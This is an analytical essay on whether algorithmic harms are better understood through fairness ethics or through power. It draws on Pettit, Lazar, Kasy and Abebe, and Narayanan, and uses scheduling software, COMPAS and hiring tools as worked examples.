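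Yet Pettit's own account leaves room for doubt about this case. If social norms can be enough to restrain the powerful, a severe labour shortage might be too, because workers would leave as soon as the chain cut their hours. Whether the chain dominates them would then depend on the local labour market as well as on the formal right to change the schedule. But a labour shortage is a fragile protection, and a weaker one for workers who can't easily move.

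Niko Kolodny, whose work Pettit is answering, thinks the real objection is to subordination, which means being placed below another person in a social hierarchy. On Pettit's reading, subordination requires that the stronger person use or welcome the power, or that the weaker one submit to it. If no manager enjoyed being able to take away the good shifts, and Denise neither feared nor flattered anyone because of it, there might be no subordination. Pettit illustrates the difference between subordination and domination with Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. If Torvald were entirely well-meaning, Nora's subordination could end, but the law would still leave her in his power. A change of attitude may therefore be enough to end subordination, but domination calls for a rule that limits what the employer can do.

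The paint shop shows the opposite problem. Its tool rejects Denise because it marks down women with gaps in their job histories more than men with the same gaps. She loses an afternoon and finds an equally good job next door within a week. The shop has treated her unfairly, but its power over her was small in degree and narrow in scope. The shop could reject her at will, but she could also refuse to work there, and neither fact gave one much power over the other.

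A defender of the power framing could say that the bias matters because it repeats a much older disadvantage. That helps to explain why it is worse than an equally strong bias against people whose surnames begin with Q. But if the tool rejected someone because her surname was Quinn, she would also have a complaint, and it would not depend on any history of oppression. The ethics framing accounts for her complaint as well as for complaints about the original bias.

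In the town where every employer uses unstable shifts, each shop adopted them to match its rivals' prices. The software predicts customer numbers accurately and treats women and men alike. A worker who dislikes her hours can quit, but every other job has similarly unstable hours, so she cannot arrange regular childcare or take an evening course. Each employer controls only its own schedule, not the range of jobs available in the town.

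Philosophers disagree about whether this is domination. Pettit requires an actual agent, which can be a company or an organised group, and the employers have not organised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives one reason for this requirement. If any collection of people who could conceivably gang up on someone already dominated her, everyone would always be dominated, and calling someone dominated would lose its point. Others think the requirement excludes too much. Nineteenth-century labour republicans argued that workers who owned no land or tools had to accept some boss, even if no particular boss could force them to accept him. On this view, the economic structure itself dominates them. Republicans usually answer that structures give agents the power to dominate but do not themselves dominate anyone.

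Lazar also reserves "power" for agents, while accepting that social structures often determine who has it. This usage is more useful because it separates the question of how to limit an agent's power from the question of how to change the conditions the agent operates under. Limiting what one employer may do to its staff reduces domination, but it may do little about unstable hours if that employer then loses business to a nearby competitor. A rule for the whole town would apply to all the competing employers at once.

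So the power framing fits the third case badly unless it includes structural injustice as well as domination. There may be no offender, but Pettit thinks the workers would still have a complaint, addressed to the state because it can put things right, even if it did not cause the problem. Young looks for responsibility more widely. She contrasts the search for a guilty party with what she calls political responsibility, and suggests that people consider their connection to the injustice, their power to change it, and their privilege and interest in the matter. On this basis, a large chain would bear more responsibility than a shop with two employees, even if both had followed the same rules.

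### When software governs

Lazar uses the term "Automatic Authorities" for automated systems that people use to exercise power by substantially determining what others may know, what they may have and what their options will be. Employers had power over workers' schedules long before they had software, but automation can increase the degree, scope and concentration of that power.

Automated enforcement can make a rule harsher in practice without changing its wording. A manager might overlook three late arrivals out of four, while software could penalize every one. If the penalty is $20, the expected cost of arriving late rises from $5 to $20. Lazar gives the example of a leased car that software disables as soon as the driver misses a payment. The lender no longer has to rely on uncertain debt collection, so its threat carries more weight.

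Automation also lets one decision affect many people. Lazar points out that the chief executive of Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, could influence thousands of bail decisions across several jurisdictions by choosing one understanding of fairness over another. Northpointe's preference for predictive parity, which looked like a statistical judgement in the dispute with ProPublica, was also an exercise of power. Before such software existed, no individual could have influenced bail across those jurisdictions without going through legislatures or courts.

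It may be unclear whether the software holds power or merely transmits someone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on domination gives a possible example of mastery without a human master: warehouse and delivery workers whose "algo-bosses" assign their workloads and can cut their hours or dismiss them, usually with no way to contest the decision. Lazar would look for effective control. If head office can change what the software does, head office has the power. Denise's shift software is an easy case, since someone at head office can readily change its settings. But if a system learns its own rules and acts too fast and on too large a scale for its operators to control, the system itself may exercise power, even if it is neither conscious nor morally responsible.

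According to Lazar, exercising power over others raises three presumptive objections, whatever the power is for. It may restrict individual freedom, it places people in unequal relations, and it may prevent a community from deciding collectively how to live. A sufficiently good result might outweigh these objections, but it does not fully answer them. To do that, those in power must meet three standards, which he sums up as "what", "how" and "who".

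The first is what the power is used for. The generous schedule does well here because it gives people hours that suit them. The second is how the power is used. Lazar draws on the rule of law to argue that similar cases should be treated similarly, people should be able to understand and contest decisions, and those who persistently misuse their power should face review and possible dismissal. The chain fails this standard if it can withdraw Denise's Fridays without giving a reason. The third is whether the right people are in charge. Lazar argues that the more an institution pervades people's lives, the more important it is that the authority to run it comes from them.

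Contact tracing during the Covid-19 pandemic shows why it can matter who makes a decision, even if the decision is sensible. A central database of people's contacts might have helped public health officials, with some loss of privacy. To work properly on most phones, an app had to use a protocol from Apple and Google, and the two companies chose a decentralised design that could not support manual tracing. Lazar leaves open whether they struck the right balance, but he objects that the choice belonged to democratic health authorities.

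Companies can reply that their own staff, such as Denise, agreed to work for them and can leave. Anderson answers that looking only at how workers enter and leave a contract hides the time in between, when they have to follow orders. How much the right to leave protects them also depends on whether they have better alternatives, such as a shop next door with stable hours. It protects them very little in the town where every shop has the same schedule. Lazar himself does not think every use of AI must meet such demanding procedural standards. They apply most clearly when software is used to govern by setting and enforcing rules, as a shift system does.

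### Whether power is a moral complaint

The main argument against treating ethics and power as rivals is that criticizing power requires ethics. Power is often harmless or useful, as with the power of judges over defendants, teachers over pupils and parents over small children. Someone who condemns an employer's power therefore needs a standard that distinguishes it from these cases, and a standard for deciding which relations between people are acceptable is a moral standard.

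Pettit defines "arbitrary" power as unchecked power, but calling such power bad still requires a moral claim. Whether power is unchecked is a factual matter. An investigator could establish that head office can change the schedule without consulting anyone, and would not have to judge whether it ought to have that power. But to call this bad, the investigator would need a reason, such as Pettit's moral claims that people should be able to live without depending on another's will and that some choices matter enough to deserve special protection.

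*Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* (Balch, 2024) criticises "algorithmic reformism", the effort to make algorithms fairer and more transparent while leaving the surrounding power structure alone. Balch argues that economic power dominates the way people research, develop and deploy algorithms, and he wants to give more control to the people who use them. Yet he judges the present arrangement against three moral principles taken from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright: equality, democracy and sustainability. Without those principles, his diagram of who controls whom would describe how power is distributed but give no reason to change it.

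The argument succeeds, but it does not show that fairness is the relevant standard or that the harm lies in a system's design. A person can hold on moral grounds that no employer should have unchecked control over schedules, and conclude that the generous software is part of the problem, however well it works. The two framings can still lead to different diagnoses of the same case.

Elettra Bietti's *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) warns against two mistakes that make ethics and power look more opposed than they are. Ethics washing is the use of ethical language, principles or advisory boards to make a company look responsible and to discourage regulation. Ethics bashing is the reaction that dismisses ethics and moral philosophy altogether because companies have misused ethical language. Bietti thinks both reduce ethics to an instrument. She defends moral philosophy as a form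 of inquiry that can evaluate competing policies, including letting companies regulate themselves. On this view, ethicists can criticise sham ethics boards, and such boards are no reason to abandon ethics.

Rosalie Waelen goes further in *Why AI Ethics Is a Critical Theory* (2022). A critical theory, in this sense, tries to diagnose and change society in order to free people from domination. Waelen argues that AI ethics already resembles one, because its usual principles are largely about power. For example, privacy limits what others can learn about a person and use to influence her, and transparency helps people challenge those who make decisions about them. Denise's demand to know why she received a warning can likewise be read as both a request for information and an attempt to hold her employer to account.

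Waelen's interpretation shows what common principles could mean, but organisations may apply them more narrowly. For example, a chain could meet a transparency principle by publishing a clear description of its absence rule, while still refusing to let anyone challenge a warning. Workers would then understand the decision but have no more power over it than before.

*Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) connects the framings more definitely, using the political philosophy of John Rawls. Rawls held that principles of justice apply to the "basic structure" of society, meaning major institutions such as the constitution, property and the economy, because these have profound effects on people's lives from the start. Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, argues that these institutions now consist of people and technology working together. When AI helps decide who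 gets bail, welfare or credit, it is part of how an institution distributes benefits and burdens, so Rawls's principles apply to it too.

Institutions must therefore be able to justify their systems publicly, in terms that people with different moral outlooks could accept, so a purely private goal is not enough in certain public contexts. Developers should test systems before use and explain their performance in ordinary language. Citizens need equal basic liberties, which may now include protection from intrusive surveillance. Opportunities must be substantively fair, which requires taking account of the disadvantages people bring with them as well as avoiding discrimination at the moment of decision. Under Rawls's difference principle, social and economic inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

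These demands go beyond a fairness metric because they cover the institution around the model. If they were applied to hourly work, it would matter whether unstable shifts leave the worst-off workers better or worse off than a feasible alternative. It is less clear how directly the demands bind a single shop, because Rawls's principles govern the basic structure of society and leave people relatively free to pursue their own aims elsewhere. The paint shop's tool has little effect on anyone's prospects in life, but similar tools used across a whole labour market could have a large effect. Gabriel's approach therefore works best for the large institutions and widespread practices that also concern Young, and on its own is less help to someone with a complaint against one employer.

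### Ethics in practice

Critics can accept all of this and still object that ethics, as companies practise it, leaves out power. A company can audit whether its model treats groups alike without considering whether it should control the system at all. Lazar observes that supporters of AI ethics principles sometimes imply that socially acceptable goals are enough, which addresses his "what" question but not the other two. Balch adds that large technology companies have heavily influenced the standards for responsible machine learning, and that organisations with less money find those standards difficult to meet. As a result, ethical standards can strengthen the companies they were supposed to restrain.

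In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) produced the best-known count of what researchers in the field write about. They collected every paper from two leading conferences, FAccT and AIES, between 2018 and 2021, and analysed 526 of them. Two people independently classified most of the papers after reading the abstract, introduction and closing sections, and their classifications agreed closely. One scale recorded how seriously each paper dealt with the unequal effects of algorithmic systems on different groups.

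Forty per cent of the papers did not mention unequal effects, and another 31 per cent mentioned them without significant discussion. But the share that made these effects their main subject or discussed them substantially rose from 12 per cent in 2018 to 37 per cent in 2021, while the share that did not mention them fell from 61 to 29 per cent. Birhane and colleagues also found that many papers citing ProPublica's COMPAS investigation used its data to test a fairer predictor, with little attention to how the data were produced or what "reoffending" means when police treat some communities as more suspect than others.

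These figures support the charge of neglect only indirectly, because the scale measured attention to unequal effects rather than attention to power. A paper devoted to a model's errors about women could get the highest rating without discussing who controls the model. A paper on China's social credit system did not fit the classification well, although a state that monitors and rewards its citizens' behaviour is clearly exercising power. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their scheme. They also did not study what companies do. Academic papers may be more critical than corporate ethics teams, or just more abstract, and we cannot tell which from a count of papers.

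The reply about practice is still plausible even without a survey, because companies can repair a model without giving up any control over it, whereas answering Lazar's third question might lead to the conclusion that someone else should decide. Suppose Denise's chain appoints an ethics board that the chief executive can dissolve at any time. The board could examine the shift software, find it fair, and still recommend that workers have a veto over future changes, but the chief executive would decide whether to give them one.

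## Who chooses what the system optimises

If workers at Denise's chain got a veto over the shift software, they might use it on a setting that fairness audits don't examine. Head office has set the software to lower the wage bill per sale. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software is comparing two schedules for the same week and the same expected sales. One costs $9,400 in wages and changes 30 shifts at short notice, while the other costs $9,500 and changes only 5. The software picks the cheaper schedule. If head office added a $10 charge to the calculation for every late change, and left the data and the sales forecast as they were, the totals would be $9,700 and $9,550, and the software would pick the steadier schedule. Any charge above $4 would be enough.

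Some critics think that most of the harm from algorithmic decision systems comes from choices like this one, made by people who don't have to live with the results. The AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri expressed this view in the title of a 2020 essay in *Nature*, *Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair, ask how it shifts power*. As Birhane and colleagues summarise the essay, ethical work on AI has to improve the material conditions of the most marginalised people and shift power from the most powerful to the least. One can happen without the other. A $10 charge would give Denise better hours but no more power, because head office could remove it the following week.

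*The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) tries to turn the slogan into advice for product managers. It argues that "bias" has too many mathematical definitions for engineers to work with and misses harms such as exaggerated claims about what a product can do. It recommends teaching managers how imbalances of power cause harm, and encouraging companies to discuss what they will and won't do. This could improve a product, but the company would still decide the outcome of the discussion. The advice also leaves open how anyone could tell whether power had shifted.

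### Three limits of fairness

Kasy and Abebe make the argument more exactly, starting with fairness metrics based on merit. In their model, a profit-maximising employer hires everyone whose expected merit, M, exceeds the cost of hiring, c. Kasy and Abebe object that any inequality that differences in M can justify counts as fair under these metrics. The metrics also cover only how the algorithm treats people, not how well off those people already are. And because they compare groups, they don't measure inequality within a group.

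A short proof supports the objection about merit. Suppose M is either 1 or 0, c lies between the two, and the employer can predict M perfectly. The most profitable policy is to hire everyone whose M is 1 and nobody else. Average merit among new hires is then 1 in every group, which satisfies predictive parity. The employer makes no mistakes, so the error rates are zero in every group. If M is 1 for 80 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, an employer who hires those 80 men and 20 women passes both tests, regardless of why M is so unequal.

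Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, imagines a company that promotes the employees it expects to add most to profits. Its algorithm passes over Lakisha, who is likely to have children, and Jamal, who is likely to have elderly relatives to look after, because these responsibilities could make them less available outside regular hours. An economist then testifies that the system is not discriminatory because it maximises profit as intended. In Kasy's view, most definitions of fairness encode the interests of the owners while seeming to protect disadvantaged groups.

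Kasy acknowledges that this criticism does not apply to demographic parity, because that measure compares hiring rates without considering merit. Hiring 80 men and 20 women violates it.

The results for the other metrics depend heavily on the assumption of perfect prediction. Kasy proves that an employer whose profits are close enough to the maximum must also nearly satisfy these metrics, but the shortfall in profit may have to be very small. Suppose that 500 women and 500 men apply, half of each group is qualified, and c is 0.6, so that each qualified hire earns the employer 0.4. Hiring all 500 qualified people would earn 200. An employer who hired all of them except 25 of the women would earn 190, or 95 per cent of the maximum, while rejecting one in ten qualified women and no qualified men.

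Real employers are usually much further from the maximum, because reaching it requires knowing everyone's M. Kasy notes that they may measure the wrong thing, have performance records only for people they once chose to hire, or have too few records to learn from. The proof shows what these metrics would permit if prediction were perfect, but it gives little reason to think that today's profit-seeking employers already satisfy them.

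### When a fairer rule makes people less equal

Kasy and Abebe use the end of an affirmative action scheme to illustrate the narrow focus on the algorithm. Suppose there are 200 women and 200 men, and half of each group has a merit of 1 while the rest have a merit of 0. The men start with one unit more income than the women, and a job adds one unit to anyone's income. A subsidy leads the employer to hire every woman, but only the men with a merit of 1. This violates predictive parity, because average merit is 0.5 among the women hired and 1 among the men hired. When the subsidy ends, the employer stops hiring the 100 women with a merit of 0. Predictive parity now holds, but those women have no income, and the variance of income across all 400 people has risen from 0.19 to 0.50.

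In another example, the law requires predictive parity. A person's merit, M, can now be 0, 1, 2 or 3, the employer observes it exactly, and each hire costs 0.7. The person's outcome, Y, equals M, plus 1 if she gets the job. The table applies the example to 400 women and 400 men.

| Group | Merit | People | Y before the law | Y after the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0 | 100 | 0 (not hired) | 0 (not hired) |
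| Women | 1 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Women | 2 | 100 | 3 | 3 |
| Women | 3 | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| Men | 1 | 200 | 2 | 1 (not hired) |
| Men | 2 | 200 | 3 | 3 |

Before the law takes effect, the employer hires everyone whose merit is at least 1. Average merit is 2 among the women it hires and 1.5 among the men, so its hiring fails predictive parity even though it has perfect information and maximises profit. The earlier proof therefore holds only when merit is yes-or-no.

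To comply with the law, the employer stops hiring the 200 men whose merit is 1. Average merit among new hires is now 2 in both groups, but the variance of Y has risen from 1.24 (1.23 if rounded correctly) to 1.61. No one is better off, and the whole increase comes from greater inequality among the men, which a comparison of group averages would not show. The gap between the groups is as large as before, but it now favours the women, whose average Y is 2.25, while the men's has fallen from 2.5 to 2.

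The employer could also have complied by hiring the 100 women whose merit is 0, which would have made average merit 1.5 in both groups. This would have cost 100 × 0.7, or 70 units of profit, whereas turning away the 200 men cost 200 × 0.3, or 60. If each hire had cost 0.6, the figures would have been 60 and 80, and the employer would have preferred to hire everyone. The variance of Y would then have fallen to 0.75. So a fairness law can increase inequality, as Kasy and Abebe say, but a small change in the cost of hiring reverses their result. The example also illustrates their concern with power, because the law set the metric but the employer still chose how to meet it, and turned away 200 men to save 10 units of profit.

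### The COMPAS figures

Kasy and Abebe also test their argument on ProPublica's COMPAS data, using days in jail as the outcome that matters to defendants. They compare the actual risk scores with two imagined alternatives. In the "affirmative action" scenario, they lower every Black defendant's score by one point and raise every white defendant's by one. In the "perfect predictability" scenario, defendants who went on to reoffend get a 10 and everyone else gets a 1.

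| | Affirmative action | Actual scores | Perfect predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, among Black defendants scored above 4 | 67% | 64% | 100% |
| Reoffended, among white defendants scored above 4 | 55% | 60% | 100% |
| Average days in jail, Black defendants | 49.1 | 53.0 | 65.9 |
| Average days in jail, white defendants | 36.9 | 29.5 | 42.9 |
| Racial gap in days | 12.2 | 23.5 | 23.0 |
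| Spread of jail time, all defendants (interquartile range, days) | 23.8 | 25.0 | 59.9 |

Predictive parity improves from left to right, as the gap in reoffending shrinks from 12 percentage points to 4 and then to none. Kasy and Abebe write that inequality also increases at each step, between and within racial groups. Their figures only partly support this. The racial gap in jail time nearly doubles between the first scenario and the second, then falls slightly. The relative gap falls a good deal, from Black defendants spending 1.8 times as long in jail as white defendants under the actual scores to about 1.5 times as long under perfect prediction. The overall spread widens at each step, but it is measured across all defendants, so it can't show what happens within each racial group.

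The jail times are also estimates. Kasy and Abebe assume that among defendants with the same recorded characteristics, who gets a higher or lower score is as good as random, and they admit that this is a strong assumption. They do not explain why perfect prediction adds 13 days to the average stay even though slightly fewer defendants score above 4.

The comparison between the first two columns is still evidence that a fairness metric and equality can conflict. But both this comparison and the invented examples are evidence about inequality. None of the figures depends on who chose the objective, so the table could have been the same in a county whose residents had voted for COMPAS.

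### Reading power from decisions

To measure power, Kasy and Abebe reverse a method from the economics of taxation. An economist designing a tax or benefit usually first decides how much a dollar's worth of benefit to each person should count, which is called that person's welfare weight. The economist then looks for the policy that produces the greatest weighted benefit after costs. Kasy and Abebe start from the decisions an institution has made and work out which weights would justify them. *The Political Economy of AI* (Kasy, 2024) describes these weights as a measure of effective social power, because they indicate whose interests the powerful are serving.

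Suppose that a predictable shift costs Denise's chain $30 a week. It is worth $40 to Martin, who works in the warehouse, and $100 to Denise, who would otherwise need emergency childcare. The chain gives it only to Martin. For this to be the best decision, the weighted benefit to Martin must exceed the cost:

ω × 40 > 30, so Martin's weight is above 0.75

The weighted benefit to Denise must be less than the cost:

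ω × 100 < 30, so Denise's weight is below 0.30

The chain has therefore acted as if a dollar of benefit to Martin mattered more than two and a half times as much as a dollar of benefit to Denise.

Decisions of this kind only narrow the range of possible weights, and often they don't show favouritism. If the chain had given the shift only to Denise, her weight would be above 0.30 and Martin's below 0.75, so the two could be equal at 0.5.

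Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, applied a similar method to PROGRESA, a large anti-poverty programme in Mexico. They found that the programme's decisions implied a weight 11.7 per cent lower for indigenous households than for others, even though it gave them priority. This estimate allows for the fact that indigenous households gained much more from the programme than other households did. If their needs had counted equally, they would have had even higher priority.

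A low weight does not by itself show a lack of power, because it can also result from a mistake. Björkegren and colleagues include an error term in their model to allow for mistakes, but Kasy and Abebe's formula has none. Suppose the chain gives Martin and Denise equal weights of 1, but its software wrongly estimates that a predictable shift is worth only $25 to Denise. The chain will give Martin the shift, because $40 is more than $30, and refuse Denise, because $25 is less. These are the same decisions as before, so anyone who knew the shift's true value to Denise would again calculate a weight below 0.30 for her.

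One way to find out whether the low weight came from a mistake would be to give head office the correct figure and see whether Denise gets her shift. If she doesn't, her interests probably do count for less. Even a mistake may be related to power, though, because the warehouse may have a union representative who corrects the chain's estimates every month, while nobody does this for the tills.

Using the weights to measure power has a deeper problem. The generous schedule would score very well because it implies a high weight for every worker, yet head office could withdraw it at any time. Implied weights can show whose interests a decision serves, but a worker can be well served by a decision she had no say in.

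### The means of prediction

*The Means of Prediction* (Kasy, 2025) defines AI as automated decision-making that maximises a measurable reward, so someone has to choose the reward. Because people's interests conflict, almost any choice creates winners and losers. The choice belongs to whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy needed to build AI, which Kasy calls the means of prediction. In a capitalist society, their owners are mostly private companies, which choose objectives that serve profit. When AI harms people, it is usually because it has succeeded at an objective that was good for its owners and bad for others.

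Kasy contrasts this with a habit he sees among computer scientists of assuming that any problem with AI must be an optimisation error. If a hiring algorithm raises profits by ruling out applicants who are likely to have family-care responsibilities, nothing has gone wrong from the employer's point of view, and a more accurate algorithm would rule those applicants out more reliably.

This explains Denise's unstable shifts well, since they save the chain $100 a week. It is less convincing as an explanation of the warning she received because the time clock lost her record. Nobody at the chain wanted the clock to fail, and disciplining a reliable worker earns the chain nothing. The objective may still have played a part, if head office tolerated unreliable clocks because the mistakes mainly affected workers. Kasy says only that optimisation errors are not usually the problem, and establishing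 how often he is right would require a count of actual cases.

Kasy's remedy is democratic control, which gives the people affected by a system's decisions a say in its objective. He expects little from persuading engineers and managers to behave ethically, because they have to pursue profit whatever their personal qualities. This is a serious problem for the advice that *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* gives product managers. Kasy looks instead to people outside management who can make a harmful objective expensive, for instance through strikes, boycotts, bad publicity, lawsuits or regulation.

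Giving each person control over her own data would not be enough. *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (Kasy, 2026) explains that machine learning finds patterns across many people, so one person's data affect decisions about others. Kasy gives the example of a health insurer that uses volunteers' data to learn to predict a disease from publicly available characteristics, and then refuses to cover anyone likely to have it. Similarly, even if Denise withheld her job history from research into who quits early, the chain could learn from other applicants that people with two-year gaps tend to leave, and apply that pattern to her when she next sought a job. Kasy concludes that people have to make decisions about data collectively.

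He suggests two ways of doing this without relying only on national elections. Under sortition, a randomly selected, representative group meets regularly, learns about the issue and decides, much as a jury does. Under liquid democracy, everyone can vote on each question or delegate their vote to someone else, who may delegate it in turn. He applies the idea to workplaces as well as states, but says the book does not provide a detailed blueprint.

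The details would matter a great deal to Denise, because if warehouse workers outnumbered till staff, they could vote for an objective that kept their own shifts fixed and changed only the till staff's shifts when customer numbers changed. A randomly chosen panel would probably have the same majority, though its members would at least have to hear from the till staff before voting. Kasy supports democracy partly for its results and partly because he values self-determination for its own sake. But a worker who keeps losing the vote may feel that she has little say, so she would also need some protection that a majority could not vote away.

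### What control of the objective leaves open

Much of this argument would apply to a company that used no AI, and Kasy draws on a general case for extending democracy from politics into the economy. Control of the means of prediction also explains little about who is in charge at Denise's chain. Its software needs only sales records, workers' availability and an ordinary computer. Head office sets the objective because the company owns the shops and employs the staff. If a public body took over all the company's data and computers, head office would still decide the shifts.

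The argument is more specific to AI when control of data or computing is itself the source of power. Tao (2026), in *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, reports Kasy's point that companies can enclose data by training their models on public texts and people's online behaviour. Those companies gain control over something the public largely created, so the complaint against them differs from the one shop workers have against a shop's owner.

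Optimising software requires an explicit objective, which also helps Kasy's case even in a small workplace. A manager who writes the schedule by hand may be trying to save money, please her friends and avoid arguments, without knowing how much each matters to her. Workers could read the software's objective, dispute it and vote to add a $10 charge for late schedule changes. Kasy insists that the basic ideas are simple enough for people without technical training to take part in such decisions.

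Tao thinks Kasy underestimates the technical difficulties. People can know what a system is supposed to maximise without knowing what it does, because a complex model can rely on accidental correlations or hidden proxies (characteristics that stand in for something else). Publishing the code, the data and even the model's internal parameters may not help, since a neural network can have billions of parameters and no explanation a person could follow. Tao also points out that the book is mainly about systems that make predictions. Generative AI can produce persuasive messages and synthetic media that influence what people want before they vote on anything. Head office might use it to send each worker a tailored argument against the $10 charge.

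Kasy also recognises in *The Political Economy of AI* that an optimising system ignores whatever its objective does not measure, and that this matters more as the system gets better at optimising. If workers voted only to minimise late changes, the software might give Denise the same shift every week, from ten at night until six in the morning. They could correct that at the next vote, because everyone would notice it.

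Hidden proxies are harder to notice. Suppose a panel of workers took over the hiring score and kept its objective of reducing how many new hires leave within six months, because constant turnover makes everyone's job harder. The model might learn that applicants who can't work on school holidays tend to leave early, and reject most single parents who apply. Kasy accepts that bias can be one of the mechanisms that produce inequality, and that its importance is an empirical question. But the panel might never realise that it should check for bias unless someone compared the applicants the model rejected with those it let through.

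## Whether fairness is the wrong question to ask of an algorithm

Suppose the workers' panel does compare the applicants its model rejected with those it let through, and finds no difference between women and men. The audit is clean, but applicants may still have good reason to complain about how the chain hires. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks audits like this examine the wrong thing. His chapter on the subject dates from 2025 and appeared in 2026 in a book of paired debates. He used to belong to the movement he criticises, and he describes the years he spent co-writing a textbook on fairness in machine learning as an exercise in disillusionment.

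### The argument

A category error is the mistake of giving something a property that things of its kind can't have, as if someone asked how much Tuesday weighs. Narayanan's case against the phrase "fair algorithm" has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Harm and injustice are properties of a whole decision-making organisation, including its staff, its rules, the people it decides about and the society around it.
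2. Fairness metrics describe only the statistical model inside that organisation.
3. The model's statistics have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people.
4. Therefore, calling an algorithm fair or unfair is a category error.

Narayanan also complains that discrimination is too narrow a way to understand the harms these systems do. The chapter's abstract lists the two complaints side by side, though either could be true without the other.

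In his main thought experiment, Narayanan supposes that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS scores, and asks whether it would then be just to jail people before trial because of them. He calls this a form of "precrime", since the court locks someone up to prevent a future offence, not to punish a past one. Some critics think this fails to respect defendants as responsible agents. Defendants may also be unable to understand or challenge a score. When a court jails many people from one neighbourhood, the families and neighbours they leave behind suffer too. Narayanan doesn't take a side on precrime, but he complains that the argument about disparities has drawn attention away from these other arguments.

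A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a county has 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants who would not reoffend. If it jails 200 from each group, its false positive rates are equal, but 400 people who would not reoffend are in jail.

The example shows that a fair model can be part of an unjust practice, but not that the model's fairness is meaningless. To imagine COMPAS without the disparity, we have to understand what the disparity was, and a Black defendant could sensibly prefer the imagined version to the real one. The thought experiment therefore supports the complaint about discrimination, but gives little support to the claim that calling a model fair is a category error.

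Narayanan also explains why so many people settled on fairness. Computer scientists could turn it into a tidy mathematical problem, lawyers could apply existing discrimination law to it, and journalists found that readers understood a racial gap immediately. Companies found it much less threatening than a demand for systemic reform.

### A bandage for a bandage

Hiring software is Narayanan's example of what companies gained. Vendors advertise their bias audits, but as far as he knows none has let outsiders audit whether its product predicts how well people will do the job. The few independent tests have not been encouraging. In one, journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting ran a video interview through Retorio, a tool that scores applicants, then digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the applicant's face. Either change made the score much higher.

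Narayanan suspects that employers buy such tools because they have no good way to predict performance in many jobs, and traditional interviews aren't very effective. The software saves money, gives employers a legal defence and spares them from admitting that their hiring process is broken. It is a superficial fix for that process, and a bias audit adds another on top of it. Virginia Eubanks made a similar criticism of automated tools in social services in *Automating Inequality*, where the neglected problem was society's whole approach to poverty.

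A fairness audit can still do some good. Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply for 200 jobs, and the tool that picks among them is no better than a lottery. If it is unbiased, about 100 women will get jobs. If it favours men, perhaps only 50 will. Correcting the bias after an audit would give jobs to 50 more women and 50 fewer men, but 800 people would still be rejected for no good reason. Narayanan argues that the remaining harm is that such tools demean applicants, who have to perform for a machine and guess which tricks will work. Auditing selection rates would not reduce that harm. It also would not show that employers use these tools mostly on low-paid workers, because fairness definitions typically apply to one system at a time.

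Many scholars say or imply that small improvements, such as audits, delay deeper reform, and Narayanan concedes that this is hard to test. A city that requires bias audits probably differs in many other ways from one that doesn't, so a later difference in how their employers hire would prove little. The vendors' behaviour is evidence that audits make good publicity, but not that, without audits, anyone would have forced the vendors to show that their products work.

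### Institutions, procedures and politics

Narayanan finds three root causes behind the harms that fairness work has failed to remedy. One is broken institutions, of which statistical disparities are only a symptom. In that case, he looks to movements to reform the particular institution, such as criminal justice, though he thinks their record is mixed.

Another problem is that people have no way to challenge a decision. Governments have repeatedly used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud, often relying on flawed data and offering no appeal. In the Netherlands, the use of such a system in the 2010s led to the childcare benefits scandal, over which the prime minister and his cabinet resigned in January 2021. The tax authority had also discriminated by treating foreign nationality as a sign of risk. But even if it had accused Dutch and foreign parents at the same rate, innocent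 parents would still have had no way to clear their names. Narayanan says that organisations have been more willing to fix statistical disparities than to provide appeals, partly because appeals need staff and organisations automated in large part to save on staff.

The remaining cause is political disagreement. In 2016 Amazon used a data-driven system to choose which neighbourhoods got free same-day delivery. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and Process Mining* (2021) lists the distance to the nearest warehouse, local demand and the number of Prime subscribers among the factors, and race was not one of them. Yet Bloomberg found that Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in a qualifying neighbourhood. Narayanan doesn't know the details of the system, but he suspects that past inequality affected the choice of neighbourhoods through segregation, differences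 in income and shopping patterns. He calls the result unjust, but he is much less sure how far Amazon should go to correct it, or who should decide.

Suppose a city has 100,000 Black and 100,000 white residents, and 40 per cent of the Black residents and 80 per cent of the white residents qualify for Amazon's service. Demographic parity could require Amazon to extend the service to another 40,000 Black residents. A rule that neighbourhoods costing the same to serve must get the same service might require no change. A rule that the gap must shrink by half would require extending it to 20,000. Mathematicians can define each of these rules precisely, but the definitions don't settle which one Amazon ought to follow. Narayanan concludes that the choice should be made through democratic politics, including public debate as well as elections, and that scholars can best contribute by changing public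 opinion. He recalls a 2017 warning from his co-author Solon Barocas that many fairness techniques might be affirmative action in disguise and would meet resistance once people noticed.

This seems right about who has the authority to decide. But voters still need reasons to prefer one rule to another, and a philosopher who defends a particular standard supplies some. The case also fits poorly with the rest of Narayanan's argument. The public was alerted to Amazon's map by a comparison of the share of each racial group that the system selected, which is demographic parity applied to one company's algorithm.

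### Two earlier versions

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) had already called it a "category error" to treat fairness as something a technology can have apart from its social context. They describe five traps for researchers, including the "framing trap", which is the failure to model the entire system over which a social standard, such as fairness, is supposed to hold.

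Their example is a risk tool that comes with a guarantee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it recommends jail for 200 of 1,000 Black defendants and 200 of 1,000 white defendants, and the vendor promises equal treatment on that basis. Judges don't follow such tools consistently. If they accept 90 per cent of the recommendations to jail Black defendants and 60 per cent of those to jail white defendants, and jail nobody else, they will jail 180 Black defendants and 120 white ones. The vendor's figures are correct, but they don't guarantee equal treatment.

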